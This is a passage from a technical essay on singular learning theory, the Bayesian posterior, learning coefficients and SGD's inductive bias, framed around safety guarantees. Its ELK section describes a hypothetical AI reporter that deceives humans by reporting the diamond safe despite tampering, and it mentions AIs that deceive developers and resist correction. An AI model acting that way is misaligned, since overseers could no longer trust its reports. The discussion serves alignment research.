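# Singular learning theory as a formal account of which solutions neural network training selects

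## Why a safety guarantee needs to know which solutions training selects

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian inference behaves in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with students and collaborators for more than twenty years. Many networks can fit the same training data, and any guarantee about a trained network depends on which one training produces. AI safety researchers took an interest in the theory because it answers that question, at least for Bayesian learning.

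A neural network is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as w. Training adjusts w until the network's outputs agree with a finite set of examples. The loss is the average error at w. The empirical loss, Lₙ(w), is the average error over the n training examples. The population loss, L(w), is the average error over the whole distribution the examples came from, and nobody can compute it exactly because that distribution isn't fully available. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the empirical loss in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient g (a list of slopes, one per parameter) of the average error on a few examples, then replaces w with w − ηg, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Every step is noisy because a few examples give only an estimate of the true gradient.

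### Many networks fit the same examples

A large network has an enormous number of parameter settings that fit its examples perfectly but produce different outputs on nearly all other inputs. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) supports this with Zhang and colleagues' result that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions, including random labels.

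That result implies that passing tests can't by itself guarantee safety, because a large enough network can pass them all and still fail disastrously on another input. With n training examples, k test questions, and one further input on which a wrong answer would be a disaster, there are n + k + 1 points to fit. Some network with 2(n + k + 1) + d parameters therefore answers every training example and test question correctly and gives the disastrous answer on the last input. Each additional test question raises the required size by two parameters but doesn't rule out such a network.

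The count does not carry over directly to language models, which have billions of parameters but train on trillions of tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, because a few spare neurons that are inactive on every training input but activate on one particular other input would be enough to spoil an otherwise good network. *Learning Theory*, the agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly notes that training data fix behaviour on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions agree there and diverge elsewhere. Statisticians call this underspecification. Which of these functions training selects depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training more likely to produce one solution than others that fit equally well.

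Underspecification also causes failures without sabotage. Levine recounts the standard example, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, and the agent learned to move right. On those levels, moving right and seeking the coin produced the same behavior, so the difference appeared only when the researchers moved the coin. A held-out test with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the problem. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, conclude that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems, because two networks can perform equally well in training while computing their outputs in different ways.

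### Guarantees for the worst case

A worst-case guarantee holds for every model in a stated class. The best-known attempt to do alignment research in this spirit comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and its founder Paul Christiano. In his post *My research methodology*, Christiano aims for a competitive training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how it leads to an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. He put the chance of finding one at 25 to 50 per cent.

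The method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible situation, not necessarily a likely one, in which that strategy would yield a bad model. The builder then either shows that the situation is incoherent or starts again. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, play several rounds with an imaginary vault where an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second part, the reporter, answers questions about what is actually happening, and humans train it on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence. One possible reporter, the translator, puts the predictor's information into human terms. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer a human would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers on every training scene, so their losses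 are identical. But when the predictor predicts tampering that no human could spot, the translator reports it, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues write of the two reporters that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find". That is enough for the breaker to win, because the mere possibility of the bad reporter rules out the strategy. They set this strict standard because a method that works on human-level systems may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. Strictness also speeds up research, since finding one failure story is easier than fully describing what networks do in practice. The drawback is that the standard is hard to meet. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports a counterexample to every strategy that the group had thought of, and adds that such situations may or may not come up in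 practice.

Critics of the method object that its failure stories feature networks no real training run would produce, such as one that simulates physics at a low level. Christiano accepts that real networks will be messier, but replies that messy cognition will probably still contain steps like the simple ones, and that he knows of no alignment scheme that works because cognition is messy. This seems right, but it defends using simple test cases more than it defends counting every conceivable network against a strategy. The method does let him discard a failure story that contradicts something he is prepared to assume about the world, in which case he writes the assumption down. A commenter on the post asked how strict the standard of plausibility was, and pointed out that a loose one pushes the method towards guarding against everything that is logically possible.

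A natural step is to add an assumption about training. The guarantee would then require safety only of the networks that fit the data and that gradient descent would actually produce, rather than of every network that fits the data. This presumably excludes hypothetical networks designed to fail, since nobody built them and nothing in training would lead to them.

The new demand means little until "would actually produce" is defined. Defining it as "could produce with some probability above zero" lets nearly all the bad networks back in, because training normally starts from random parameters and the usual Gaussian distribution gives every region of parameter space some chance. A run that started at a network which fits all the data but fails elsewhere would have a gradient of zero and stay there, and a run that started close enough would stay close. Defining it as "has produced, in the runs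 we have looked at" is also inadequate. A hundred independent runs without a failure are evidence, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, but they are no evidence about failures on inputs that nobody tried, which were the reason for wanting a guarantee.

A third reading, from complexity theory, is the set of networks that gradient descent can reach in a reasonable number of steps. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that, for one class of networks, gradient descent cannot reach some targets in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), even though the network can represent them exactly. Bad local minima do not explain this failure, because under a condition on the size of the parameters every local minimum is a global one, and without that condition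 there is still always a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. The set of trainable functions can therefore be strictly smaller than the set of expressible ones, although the result is an existence proof for one architecture. The result also concerns whether descent reaches a given target when the data come from that target, whereas the two reporters in the vault both fit the same data and the question is which one descent reaches.

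For that, the assumption must include a probability for each kind of solution, given the data, the architecture and the training procedure. Nobody has such a distribution for SGD in general, but Bayesian statistics has its own distribution over solutions, the posterior.

### The posterior, and why neural networks are singular

A Bayesian begins with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters that expresses which are plausible before any data arrive. Each w assigns a probability to each example, and one common loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the probability that w assigns to all n independent examples together is exp(−n·Lₙ(w)). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior:

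posterior weight of w ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w)).

Compare a parameter that has the lowest possible loss with one whose loss is higher by Δ. The second has its weight cut by a factor exp(−nΔ). With 1,000 examples, an excess of 0.001 leaves it 37 per cent of the weight and an excess of 0.01 leaves it less than a twenty-thousandth. Roughly speaking, then, only parameters within about 1/n of the minimum still count. If two regions of parameter space contain equally good solutions, their shares of the posterior depend on how much near-optimal volume each one holds. (If one region has the lower loss, the posterior trades the difference against volume, by a formula that belongs with the theorems on the posterior.)

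This volume is easy to calculate in classical statistics because the model is assumed to be regular. A model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and any small change of parameter alters the distribution at a nonzero rate (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). The population loss then has an isolated minimum and is bowl-shaped around it. A singular model violates at least one of these two conditions.

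Neural networks break both. Many contain units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function the same. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that this kind of symmetry would be a boring technicality if it were the only kind. It holds everywhere, so it cannot favour one solution over another. The interesting degeneracy varies from place to place, because solutions that work in different ways leave different parameters free.

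In the smallest example, a network with two parameters, a and b, computes a·b·x, and the right answer is zero for every x. The average squared error is then proportional to a²b². It is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect solutions form a cross made of the two axes. At most points of the cross, the parameters can move along only one axis without raising the loss. At the centre they can move along either axis, but moving along both at once leaves the cross and raises the loss, so no bowl approximates the loss there.

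### Measuring volume by its exponent

Fix a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and Watanabe proved that under mild conditions it always shrinks according to the same kind of law:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, the learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. If λ is smaller, the volume shrinks more slowly as ε approaches 0, so near-optimal parameters are more plentiful. School mathematics is enough to find λ in small cases.

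If the loss is w² in a single parameter, w² < ε holds for w between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2·ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With d parameters, the region w₁² + … + w_d² < ε is a ball of radius √ε. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to the dth power of its radius, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) and **λ = d/2**. The steepness of the loss doesn't affect λ, but flat directions lower it. For example, the loss 100w₁² + w₂² gives an ellipse with a tenth of the circle's area, which changes c but leaves λ at 1. If ten parameters enter the loss through only eight squares, two directions are free and λ drops from 5 to 4.

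For **w⁴**, the condition w⁴ < ε gives an interval of length 2·ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. There is still exactly one perfect parameter, so counting free directions would not distinguish it from w². But at ε = 0.0001 the near-perfect interval is 0.2 long, compared with 0.02 for w².

The cross needs one integral. With loss **w₁²w₂²** on the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, the condition is |w₁w₂| < t, where t = √ε. By symmetry the area is four times the part with both parameters positive. There, for w₁ below t every w₂ up to 1 qualifies, which contributes t. For w₁ above t only w₂ < t/w₁ qualifies, and the integral of t/w₁ from t to 1 is t·log(1/t). The total is

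V(ε) = 4t + 4t·log(1/t) = 4·ε^(1/2) + 2·ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε).

As ε shrinks, the second term wins. So λ = 1/2 and, because one power of the logarithm is present, m = 2.

The same integral for w₁²w₂⁴ gives 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2), hence λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Exact areas for four losses on the same square, whose total area is 4, show how far apart the exponents drive them:

| Loss | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.000001 |
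|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 |
| w₁² (w₂ free) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

The posterior has a tolerance of about 1/n, so the two columns correspond to ten thousand and a million training examples. From the first column to the second, the area for the bowl shrinks by 99 per cent, while the area for the last loss shrinks by only about two thirds.

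If the loss is a product of terms wⱼ^(2kⱼ), then λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of variables that attain it. For other losses, a 1964 theorem of Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the loss into such a product. The change stretches volume by a factor that is itself a product of powers uⱼ^(hⱼ), so λ becomes the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). For the two-parameter bowl, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and gives a stretching factor of |u|. The term 1 + v² never vanishes, so it does not affect λ. Then k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. This calculation is usually infeasible for real networks.

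Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as a quantity of information. Each time an already small tolerance is halved, specifying the near-optimal set takes about λ more bits. That is one bit for the two-parameter bowl and a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴. They also prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not change λ. This matters in practice because rescaling a network's weights can make the same solution look sharper or flatter by older measures of curvature.

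### The local learning coefficient

So far λ has described the whole parameter space, but a training run ends at one solution, w*. A network's loss may have many local minima with different heights and degeneracy, and a single global value cannot capture these differences. In the example Murfet sketched for Filan, the loss looks like a sum of ten squares at the lowest level, nine at a slightly higher one and eight at one higher still, with learning coefficients of 5, 4.5 and 4.

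The local learning coefficient (LLC) can distinguish between solutions. Lau and colleagues draw a small closed ball around a solution w* inside which no parameter has a lower population loss, and define V(ε) as the volume of the parameters in that ball with loss within ε of the loss at w*. The LLC is the exponent with which V(ε) scales as ε goes to zero, as before. In a regular model it is d/2 at every solution, so it can't tell them apart, but in a singular model it varies from one solution to another.

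The loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows why the ball has to be small. Near the point (0, 0.5), the factor w₂⁴ is roughly constant, so the loss behaves like w₁² and the LLC is 1/2. A ball of radius 0.6 around the same point includes the origin, where the coefficient is 1/4. The volume near the origin shrinks more slowly and dominates, so the exponent for the larger ball is 1/4, which is the origin's coefficient. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) states that, in general, the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients inside it, so enlarging the ball can lower the answer but never raise it. For the same reason, Lau and colleagues require w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter nearby when they connect the LLC to the posterior. They also need a technical condition on the data, which holds automatically when the network can represent the true distribution exactly. They say it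 is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

The LLC is thus an exact property of one solution, and the posterior depends on it. Whether it can make "networks that gradient descent would actually produce" precise depends first on whether SGD selects between solutions as the posterior does. Levine calls this a central open question. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD had no rigorous justification, and a year later Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stated it as an explicit hypothesis.

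Even if SGD does select solutions that way, the selected property may have nothing to do with safety. A volume exponent does not indicate what the developer wanted. Levine notes that nothing in the theory makes the favoured solution the intended one, since a shortcut might match the intended solution on the training data and fail on other data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a case that is worse for safety, in which the misaligned solution is simpler than the aligned one.

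## What is proved about the Bayesian posterior

Before normalisation, the posterior weight of a region of parameter space is the integral of φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over that region. The region's free energy is minus the natural logarithm of this integral, so a lower free energy means a larger share of the posterior. For the whole parameter space,

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral directly for a network of any size, so statisticians approximate it for large n. In a regular model with d parameters, the free energy is roughly n·Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2)·log n, where ŵ is the best-fitting parameter. This is the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to compare models, which charges each model for its errors on the data and half of log n for every parameter. The approximation fails for singular models. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*,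 gives the formula that replaces it:

Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + Rₙ.

Here w₀ is a parameter with the lowest possible population loss, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. The remainder Rₙ is random because the data are, but its distribution converges as n grows, so it stays bounded while log n increases. Later papers usually write it as O(1). In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the older criterion.

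### Why the volume exponent multiplies log n

Suppose first that the sample is perfectly representative, so that the empirical and population losses agree, and write K(w) for the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the minimum. The factor exp(−n·L(w₀)) comes out of the integral and supplies the first term of the formula. The rest is the integral of φ(w)·exp(−n·K(w)). As before, only parameters within about 1/n of the minimum keep much of their weight, so the integral is close to V(1/n), the prior volume of that set. By the volume law this is about c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm is

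λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n − log c.

A more careful calculation groups parameters by loss, which turns the integral into ∫ n·exp(−nε)·V(ε) dε. With V(ε) = c·ε^λ and the substitution ε = s/n, the result is c·Γ(λ + 1)·n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For the loss w² with a flat prior of height 1, V(ε) = 2·ε^(1/2), and the formula gives √(π/n), the area under the Gaussian curve exp(−nw²).

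Real samples are not perfectly representative, and most of the difficulty of the proof lies there. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes the excess empirical loss Kₙ as

n·Kₙ(w) = n·K(w) − √(n·K(w))·Aₙ(w),

where Aₙ(w) is a random quantity with mean zero. For the parameters that matter, n·K(w) is about 1 or less. If Aₙ stays moderate, sampling noise changes the exponent by a moderate amount and the free energy by a bounded one, which goes into Rₙ. The trouble is that at the optimal parameters themselves Aₙ has the form 0/0. Hironaka's change of coordinates, which yields λ, also removes this division by zero, and Watanabe proves that in the new coordinates Aₙ converges to a Gaussian process (a random function whose values are jointly Gaussian).

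### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes n independent examples from one fixed distribution and a compact (closed and bounded) parameter space with some optimal parameter in its interior. It also assumes that the log-probability the model assigns to an example is an analytic function of w, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), which applies the theorem to binary data, calls the assumptions other than analyticity mild.

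Some of these assumptions are easier to accept for neural networks than others. The bound on the weights can be set so high that no training run would reach it. Independence is doubtful for text, where neighbouring words depend on each other, so it isn't obvious what n should count. Units that output zero for negative inputs make a network non-analytic at the point where they switch on. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a tiny network of this kind, whose loss is not analytic at some of its solutions. Watanabe's 2022 review extends the theory to an excess loss that is an analytic function multiplied by a positive one, but this may not cover every network with these units.

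The posterior's preference for degenerate solutions also depends on a prior that gives them some weight, as the usual Gaussian prior does. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians sometimes use, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it is zero at singularities. With this prior, λ is at least d/2 in a singular model, according to the same review.

The most demanding assumption is relatively finite variance. Let f(x, w) be the extra loss of w on example x compared with the best parameter, so that K(w) is the average of f over the distribution. The assumption is that there is a constant C such that, near the optimal parameters, the average of f² is at most C·K(w). This limits sampling noise by bounding the variance of Aₙ. Watanabe notes that the assumption holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly or if the model is regular,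 but in general fails otherwise. A neural network trained on real data probably meets neither condition.

The condition can fail when two parameters have the same population loss but make different predictions. Each does better on some examples and worse on others, and the differences average to zero. If one of them is the reference, K is zero at the other, but f² has a positive average there, so no constant C satisfies the condition. The gap between their total losses on n examples fluctuates by an amount proportional to √n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. Watanabe therefore assumes that all optimal parameters give the same probability distribution.

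### The expected error on new examples

A Bayesian predicts a new example by averaging the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the free energy Fₙ equals the total loss from predicting n examples one at a time, each from those before it. The expected loss on the next example is therefore exactly the expected value of Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ. Adding an example increases the λ·log n term in the free energy by λ·(log(n + 1) − log n), which is about λ/n, so the expected loss should exceed the best possible loss by about λ/n.

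This subtraction is only a heuristic, because a bounded remainder could still change by more than 1/n from one step to the next. As Levine states the theorem, if a model can represent the truth exactly, its expected excess loss equals λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, that loss is about 0.005. The parameter count does not appear directly in the formula, which partly explains how a very large model can still predict well.

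The result is an average over possible training sets, and it covers only new examples from the same distribution. It also applies to predictions averaged over the posterior. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that people usually train a single network by SGD and plot a different kind of generalisation error. He suggested comparing what people want from the theory with what it currently provides. For a safety guarantee, the restriction to one distribution is probably the larger gap, because the worrying inputs are those that training did not cover.

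### Choosing between regions

The formula also applies to parts of a single model. Chen and colleagues divide parameter space into finitely many regions, or phases, each with its lowest-loss parameter w* in its interior, and treat every region as a model of its own. Leaving out the smallest terms, the free energy of a region is

Fₙ(region) ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n + c,

where λ is the learning coefficient at w* and c stands for everything that grows more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior. The posterior odds between two regions are the exponential of the difference between their free energies. A difference of 10 already gives odds of 22,000 to 1, so one region usually holds nearly all the posterior. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection.

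A region can make up for a higher loss by having a lower λ. At n examples, one unit of λ offsets a loss difference of (log n)/n, which is 0.0069 at a thousand examples and 0.000014 at a million. As data accumulate, smaller improvements in loss are enough to make up for the higher λ of a more complex solution. If the constants are equal, each switch in a sequence must therefore lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before.

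In an invented example, a simple region has loss 0.12 and λ = 20, and a complex region has loss 0.10 and λ = 50. Without constant terms, their free energies are equal when 0.02·n = 30·log n, or n/log n = 1,500, so n is about 14,400.

| Examples | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, complex region | Region with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 445 | simple |
| 5,000 | 770 | 926 | simple |
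| 14,000 | 1,871 | 1,877 | simple |
| 15,000 | 1,992 | 1,981 | complex |
| 50,000 | 6,216 | 5,541 | complex |

The switch is abrupt. At 14,000 examples the odds are about 600 to 1 for the simple region, and at 15,000 they are about 100,000 to 1 for the complex one. This switch is called a Bayesian phase transition, and it happens at the critical sample size. If the complex region contains the behaviour a developer wants and the simple region contains a shortcut that is right slightly less often, the posterior favours the shortcut for the first 14,000 examples.

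When two solutions have equal loss, more data increasingly favours the one with the smaller local learning coefficient, λ. The loss terms cancel, and the odds, meaning the ratio of the two posterior masses, are the number of examples n raised to the power of the difference in λ, before constants. For example, if the difference is 3, the odds at 10,000 examples are 10,000³, or 10¹² to 1, and ten times as much data multiplies them by a thousand. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion when it applies the formula to the problem of finding a program that fits given data.

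The proof needs an extra assumption to cover the trade of loss against complexity, which it doesn't need for a comparison of exact solutions. A region whose best parameter has more than the minimum loss cannot contain an exact representation of the truth. If that parameter is also singular, relatively finite variance may fail in the region, so Chen and colleagues have to assume that it holds. For the mildest singularities, where the loss is a sum of squares with some parameters missing, simpler arguments are enough.

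The formula contains the empirical loss, which can differ by chance between two solutions with the same population loss. As a result, more data can make it harder to predict which solution the posterior favors. Suppose the two solutions make different predictions, and the difference in their losses varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 10,000 examples, their total losses will typically differ by about 10 through chance, which is less than the 27.6 contributed by a λ gap of 3. After a million examples, chance contributes about 100 and the λ gap only 41.

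This problem does not arise for two solutions that make identical predictions throughout the training distribution, because neither can fit the training data better by chance. This applies to the two reporters in the diamond vault if they agree on every scene the training distribution can produce. A safety guarantee most needs a rule for choosing between solutions in this case, and the posterior's rule also has its strongest support here.

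*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives an analogue of this formula for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces loss. The remainder is known only to grow more slowly than log n, which is a weaker result than the bounded remainder in Watanabe's theorem.

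### Whether the formula holds at realistic amounts of data

All of this uses a formula to compare regions at a particular n, but the theorem guarantees the formula only as n goes to infinity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental tension" between this use and the guarantee. How much it matters depends largely on the constants, which can be large.

Their toy network has only 18 parameters and represents six features in two dimensions. The weights of its main solutions form regular polygons. From the pentagon to the hexagon, the loss falls by 0.02055 and λ rises from 7 to 8.5. Based on those differences alone, the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 examples. But the hexagon's weights are larger, so a Gaussian prior gives them less density, which adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy. This constant is negligible asymptotically, but here it raises the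 prediction by about a third, to 601. Posterior sampling puts the switch between 600 and 700.

The constants can be much larger in larger networks. In the equal-loss example, a difference of 27.6 in the constants would cancel odds of 10¹² to 1. A standard Gaussian prior produces that difference between two solutions if the sums of their squared weights differ by 55. For a million weights with a typical size of 0.1, the sum is about 10,000, so a difference of roughly half a per cent would be enough. More data would eventually restore the preference for the lower λ, but the amount needed may far exceed what anyone has.

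Dmitry Vaintrob makes the fullest case against relying on the limit, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the theorem that, for a fixed network, the theory describes Bayesian learning correctly once there is enough data. But he calls the claim that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models, because the theorem holds the number of parameters fixed and real networks have a great many. In the worst case, the error at finite n can be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters, so a mathematical guarantee would need exponentially many examples.

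He also objects to treating singularities as exact. Almost any small disturbance of a loss function destroys a nontrivial singularity, and such disturbances are common in networks, arising for example when a few units can only approximate a smooth curve. Apart from the symmetries built into the architecture, the true infinite-data limit would then be that of a regular model.

For the one-parameter loss w⁴ + 0.001·w², the exact learning coefficient is 1/2, as in a regular model, because the square term dominates as the tolerance goes to zero. The two terms are equal at w² = 0.001, where the loss is 0.000002. With the tolerance set to one over the number of examples, this corresponds to 500,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the volume of parameters with loss below the tolerance is within 3 per cent of what w⁴ alone would give, and an exponent of 1/4 describes it well. An idealised singularity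 can therefore be a useful approximation at finite sample sizes even though it gives the wrong exponent in the limit, provided that the small effects are much smaller than the large ones, with a clear gap between them.

Vaintrob doubts that real networks have such a gap. His example is a two-layer linear network that learns a target matrix as the product of two smaller ones. The exact Bayesian answer depends only on the target's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in each main direction. The singular theory applies only if some of these values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one.

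Vaintrob reports that most singular values in trained networks instead follow a power law, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the hundredth value is 0.1585 and the next is 0.1579. Any amount of data large enough to detect one of these values will also detect the other, so there is no sensible cutoff below which to treat values as zero. He says that an approximation that uses such a cutoff gets even the power law of the free energy wrong. He leaves out much of the mathematics behind that claim and grants that matrix factorization may be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general.

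His other case is a network that learns addition modulo a fixed p. A mean-field analysis, which treats the neurons as random draws from a common distribution, predicts the network's Bayesian behaviour, and he reports that experiments confirm the prediction. The leading term of the free energy comes from a fixed contribution per neuron, not from the neighbourhood of a singularity. Its coefficient need not be rational, although λ must be. This example is harder to dismiss than a worst-case bound because it gives a rival formula that works at finite n.

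*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) adds that with finite data, the posterior spreads over a region even in a regular model, so interesting volume could also come from sources other than singularities. Training often stops well before a model has learned all it could, particularly when the model is large.

Chen and colleagues, including Murfet, gave the best reply in advance. They test by experiment whether the formula is valid for a given system and range of n, because this may be hard to settle by theory alone. That is a fair answer to the worst-case argument, and Vaintrob himself says that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic about complex systems. But it doesn't answer his two examples, and success with 18 parameters is weak evidence about a difficulty that is supposed to grow with the number of parameters.

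Part of the theory doesn't depend on the limit. If V(ε) is the prior volume with empirical loss below ε, slicing by loss works for any n. Between regions that fit equally well, the posterior therefore favours the one with more near-optimal volume at a tolerance of around 1/n. Vaintrob objects to the further step of summarising that volume by one exponent taken at zero tolerance. He is enthusiastic about experiments that measure free energy and related quantities, and would like researchers to report them without assuming that a singularity explains them. A claim about a network trained on a known number of examples could refer to the volume at this tolerance, but someone would have to measure that volume, because the theorem would not give its value.

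## What is proved about stochastic gradient descent

The posterior is a distribution over parameters, whereas a training run ends at a single setting of them. To compare the two, imagine repeating the run many times, with fresh random starting points and fresh batches of examples, and looking at how the endpoints are distributed. For one procedure that resembles training, the answer is known exactly. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, and in continuous time it follows

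dw = −∇U(w) dt + √2 dB,

where dB is a small random Gaussian push. Over a long enough time, the probability density of w settles to a multiple of exp(−U(w)). With U = n·Lₙ − log φ, that density is φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), which is the posterior.

The randomness in SGD comes only from the choice of examples in each batch, so it can be strong in some directions in parameter space and absent in others, and it changes from point to point. Proofs about SGD therefore simplify the noise, the shape of the loss near its minima, or both.

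### Bowl-shaped minima

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, study SGD with a constant learning rate η and batches of S examples. With these settings, SGD moves towards a minimum and then keeps bouncing around it, and they calculate the long-run distribution of the weights w. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance C/S, and that the steps are small enough for a continuous-time equation to approximate them. They also assume that, in the region where SGD bounces around, C is constant and the loss is a quadratic, ½wᵀAw, that curves upwards in every direction.

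Under these assumptions, the long-run distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. Its covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (η/S)·C.

The posterior near the same minimum is also Gaussian, with covariance A⁻¹/n (the loss here includes the prior). With a single parameter, SGD has variance ηC/(2SA) and the posterior has variance 1/(nA), so these are equal when η = 2S/(nC). With 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and C = 1, a learning rate of 0.02 makes SGD sample from this posterior.

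With many parameters, one learning rate usually can't make SGD's variance match the posterior variance in every direction. If the loss curves 100 times as steeply in one direction as in another, the posterior variance is 100 times larger in the flatter direction. SGD reproduces that ratio if the noise is equally strong in both directions. If the noise is instead proportional to the curvature, the equation gives Σ as a multiple of the identity matrix, so SGD spreads equally in both directions.

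Mandt and colleagues prove that multiplying each gradient by (2S/n)·C⁻¹ corrects the mismatch exactly. With a million parameters, that matrix would have a trillion entries. They also show that momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, rescales Σ without changing its shape. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the spread of SGD's parameters closely matched their prediction.

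This theorem doesn't determine which of several minima SGD selects. Every minimum it covers has λ = d/2. Along a flat direction A is zero, so the equation would require the noise there to be zero too. If the noise is not zero, the run wanders along that direction and never settles. The time to escape a minimum also typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier, so the Gaussian describes a run that is already near one particular minimum.

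### A smooth surface of minima

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyses SGD over about 1/η² steps as the learning rate η goes to zero. The minima can form a smooth surface of constant loss, but the loss must curve upwards in the same number of directions, M, at every point of the surface. The noise can have any covariance and can vary with the parameters.

The run first follows ordinary gradient descent down to the surface. Noise then keeps moving it off the surface and the gradient keeps pulling it back, so it fluctuates at a distance of about √η. Because the gradient is not exactly linear, these movements don't quite cancel, and they leave an average push of order η² per step along the surface, where no gradient opposes it. After 1/η² steps, or 10,000 steps when η = 0.01, the pushes add up to a substantial movement. Jumping over a barrier into another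 basin should take on the order of exp(1/η) steps, or about 10⁴³ for the same η.

The direction of the drift depends on the noise. One kind, label noise, comes from randomly perturbing the target outputs during training. Its covariance on the surface equals the curvature matrix, and the drift it causes lowers the sum of the curvatures. For example, if the loss is ½(ab − 1)², the perfect fits form the curve ab = 1, and the sum of the curvatures there is a² + b². A run that arrives at a = 4 and b = 0.25, where the sum is about 16, drifts along the curve towards a = b = 1, where the sum is 2.

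The value of λ is 1/2 at every point of that curve, so this preference for flat minima is not a preference for low λ. On any surface of the kind Li and colleagues assume, the loss behaves like a sum of M squares everywhere, so λ is M/2 throughout. The drift increases the constant c in the volume law V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ but does not change the exponent.

Their assumption is also less unusual than it may sound. Suppose a network with d parameters fits n examples exactly, with one output per example, and small parameter changes can adjust each of the n outputs independently. The exact fits then form a smooth surface of dimension d − n. Under squared error, the empirical loss has learning coefficient λ = n/2 at every exact fit, even if the fits behave differently on other inputs. The coefficient can differ between exact fits only if the independence condition fails at some of them.

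The theorem shows that gradient noise can change the function that training finds. Li and colleagues apply it to linear regression with d inputs, only κ of which matter. Their model expresses each coefficient in terms of squared parameters. SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ·log d examples from any starting point. Gradient descent without label noise needs on the order of d examples if it starts in the kernel regime, where the network behaves almost like a fixed linear model. With κ = 10 and d = 10,000, these are about 92 and 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

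### Zero-loss sets with singularities

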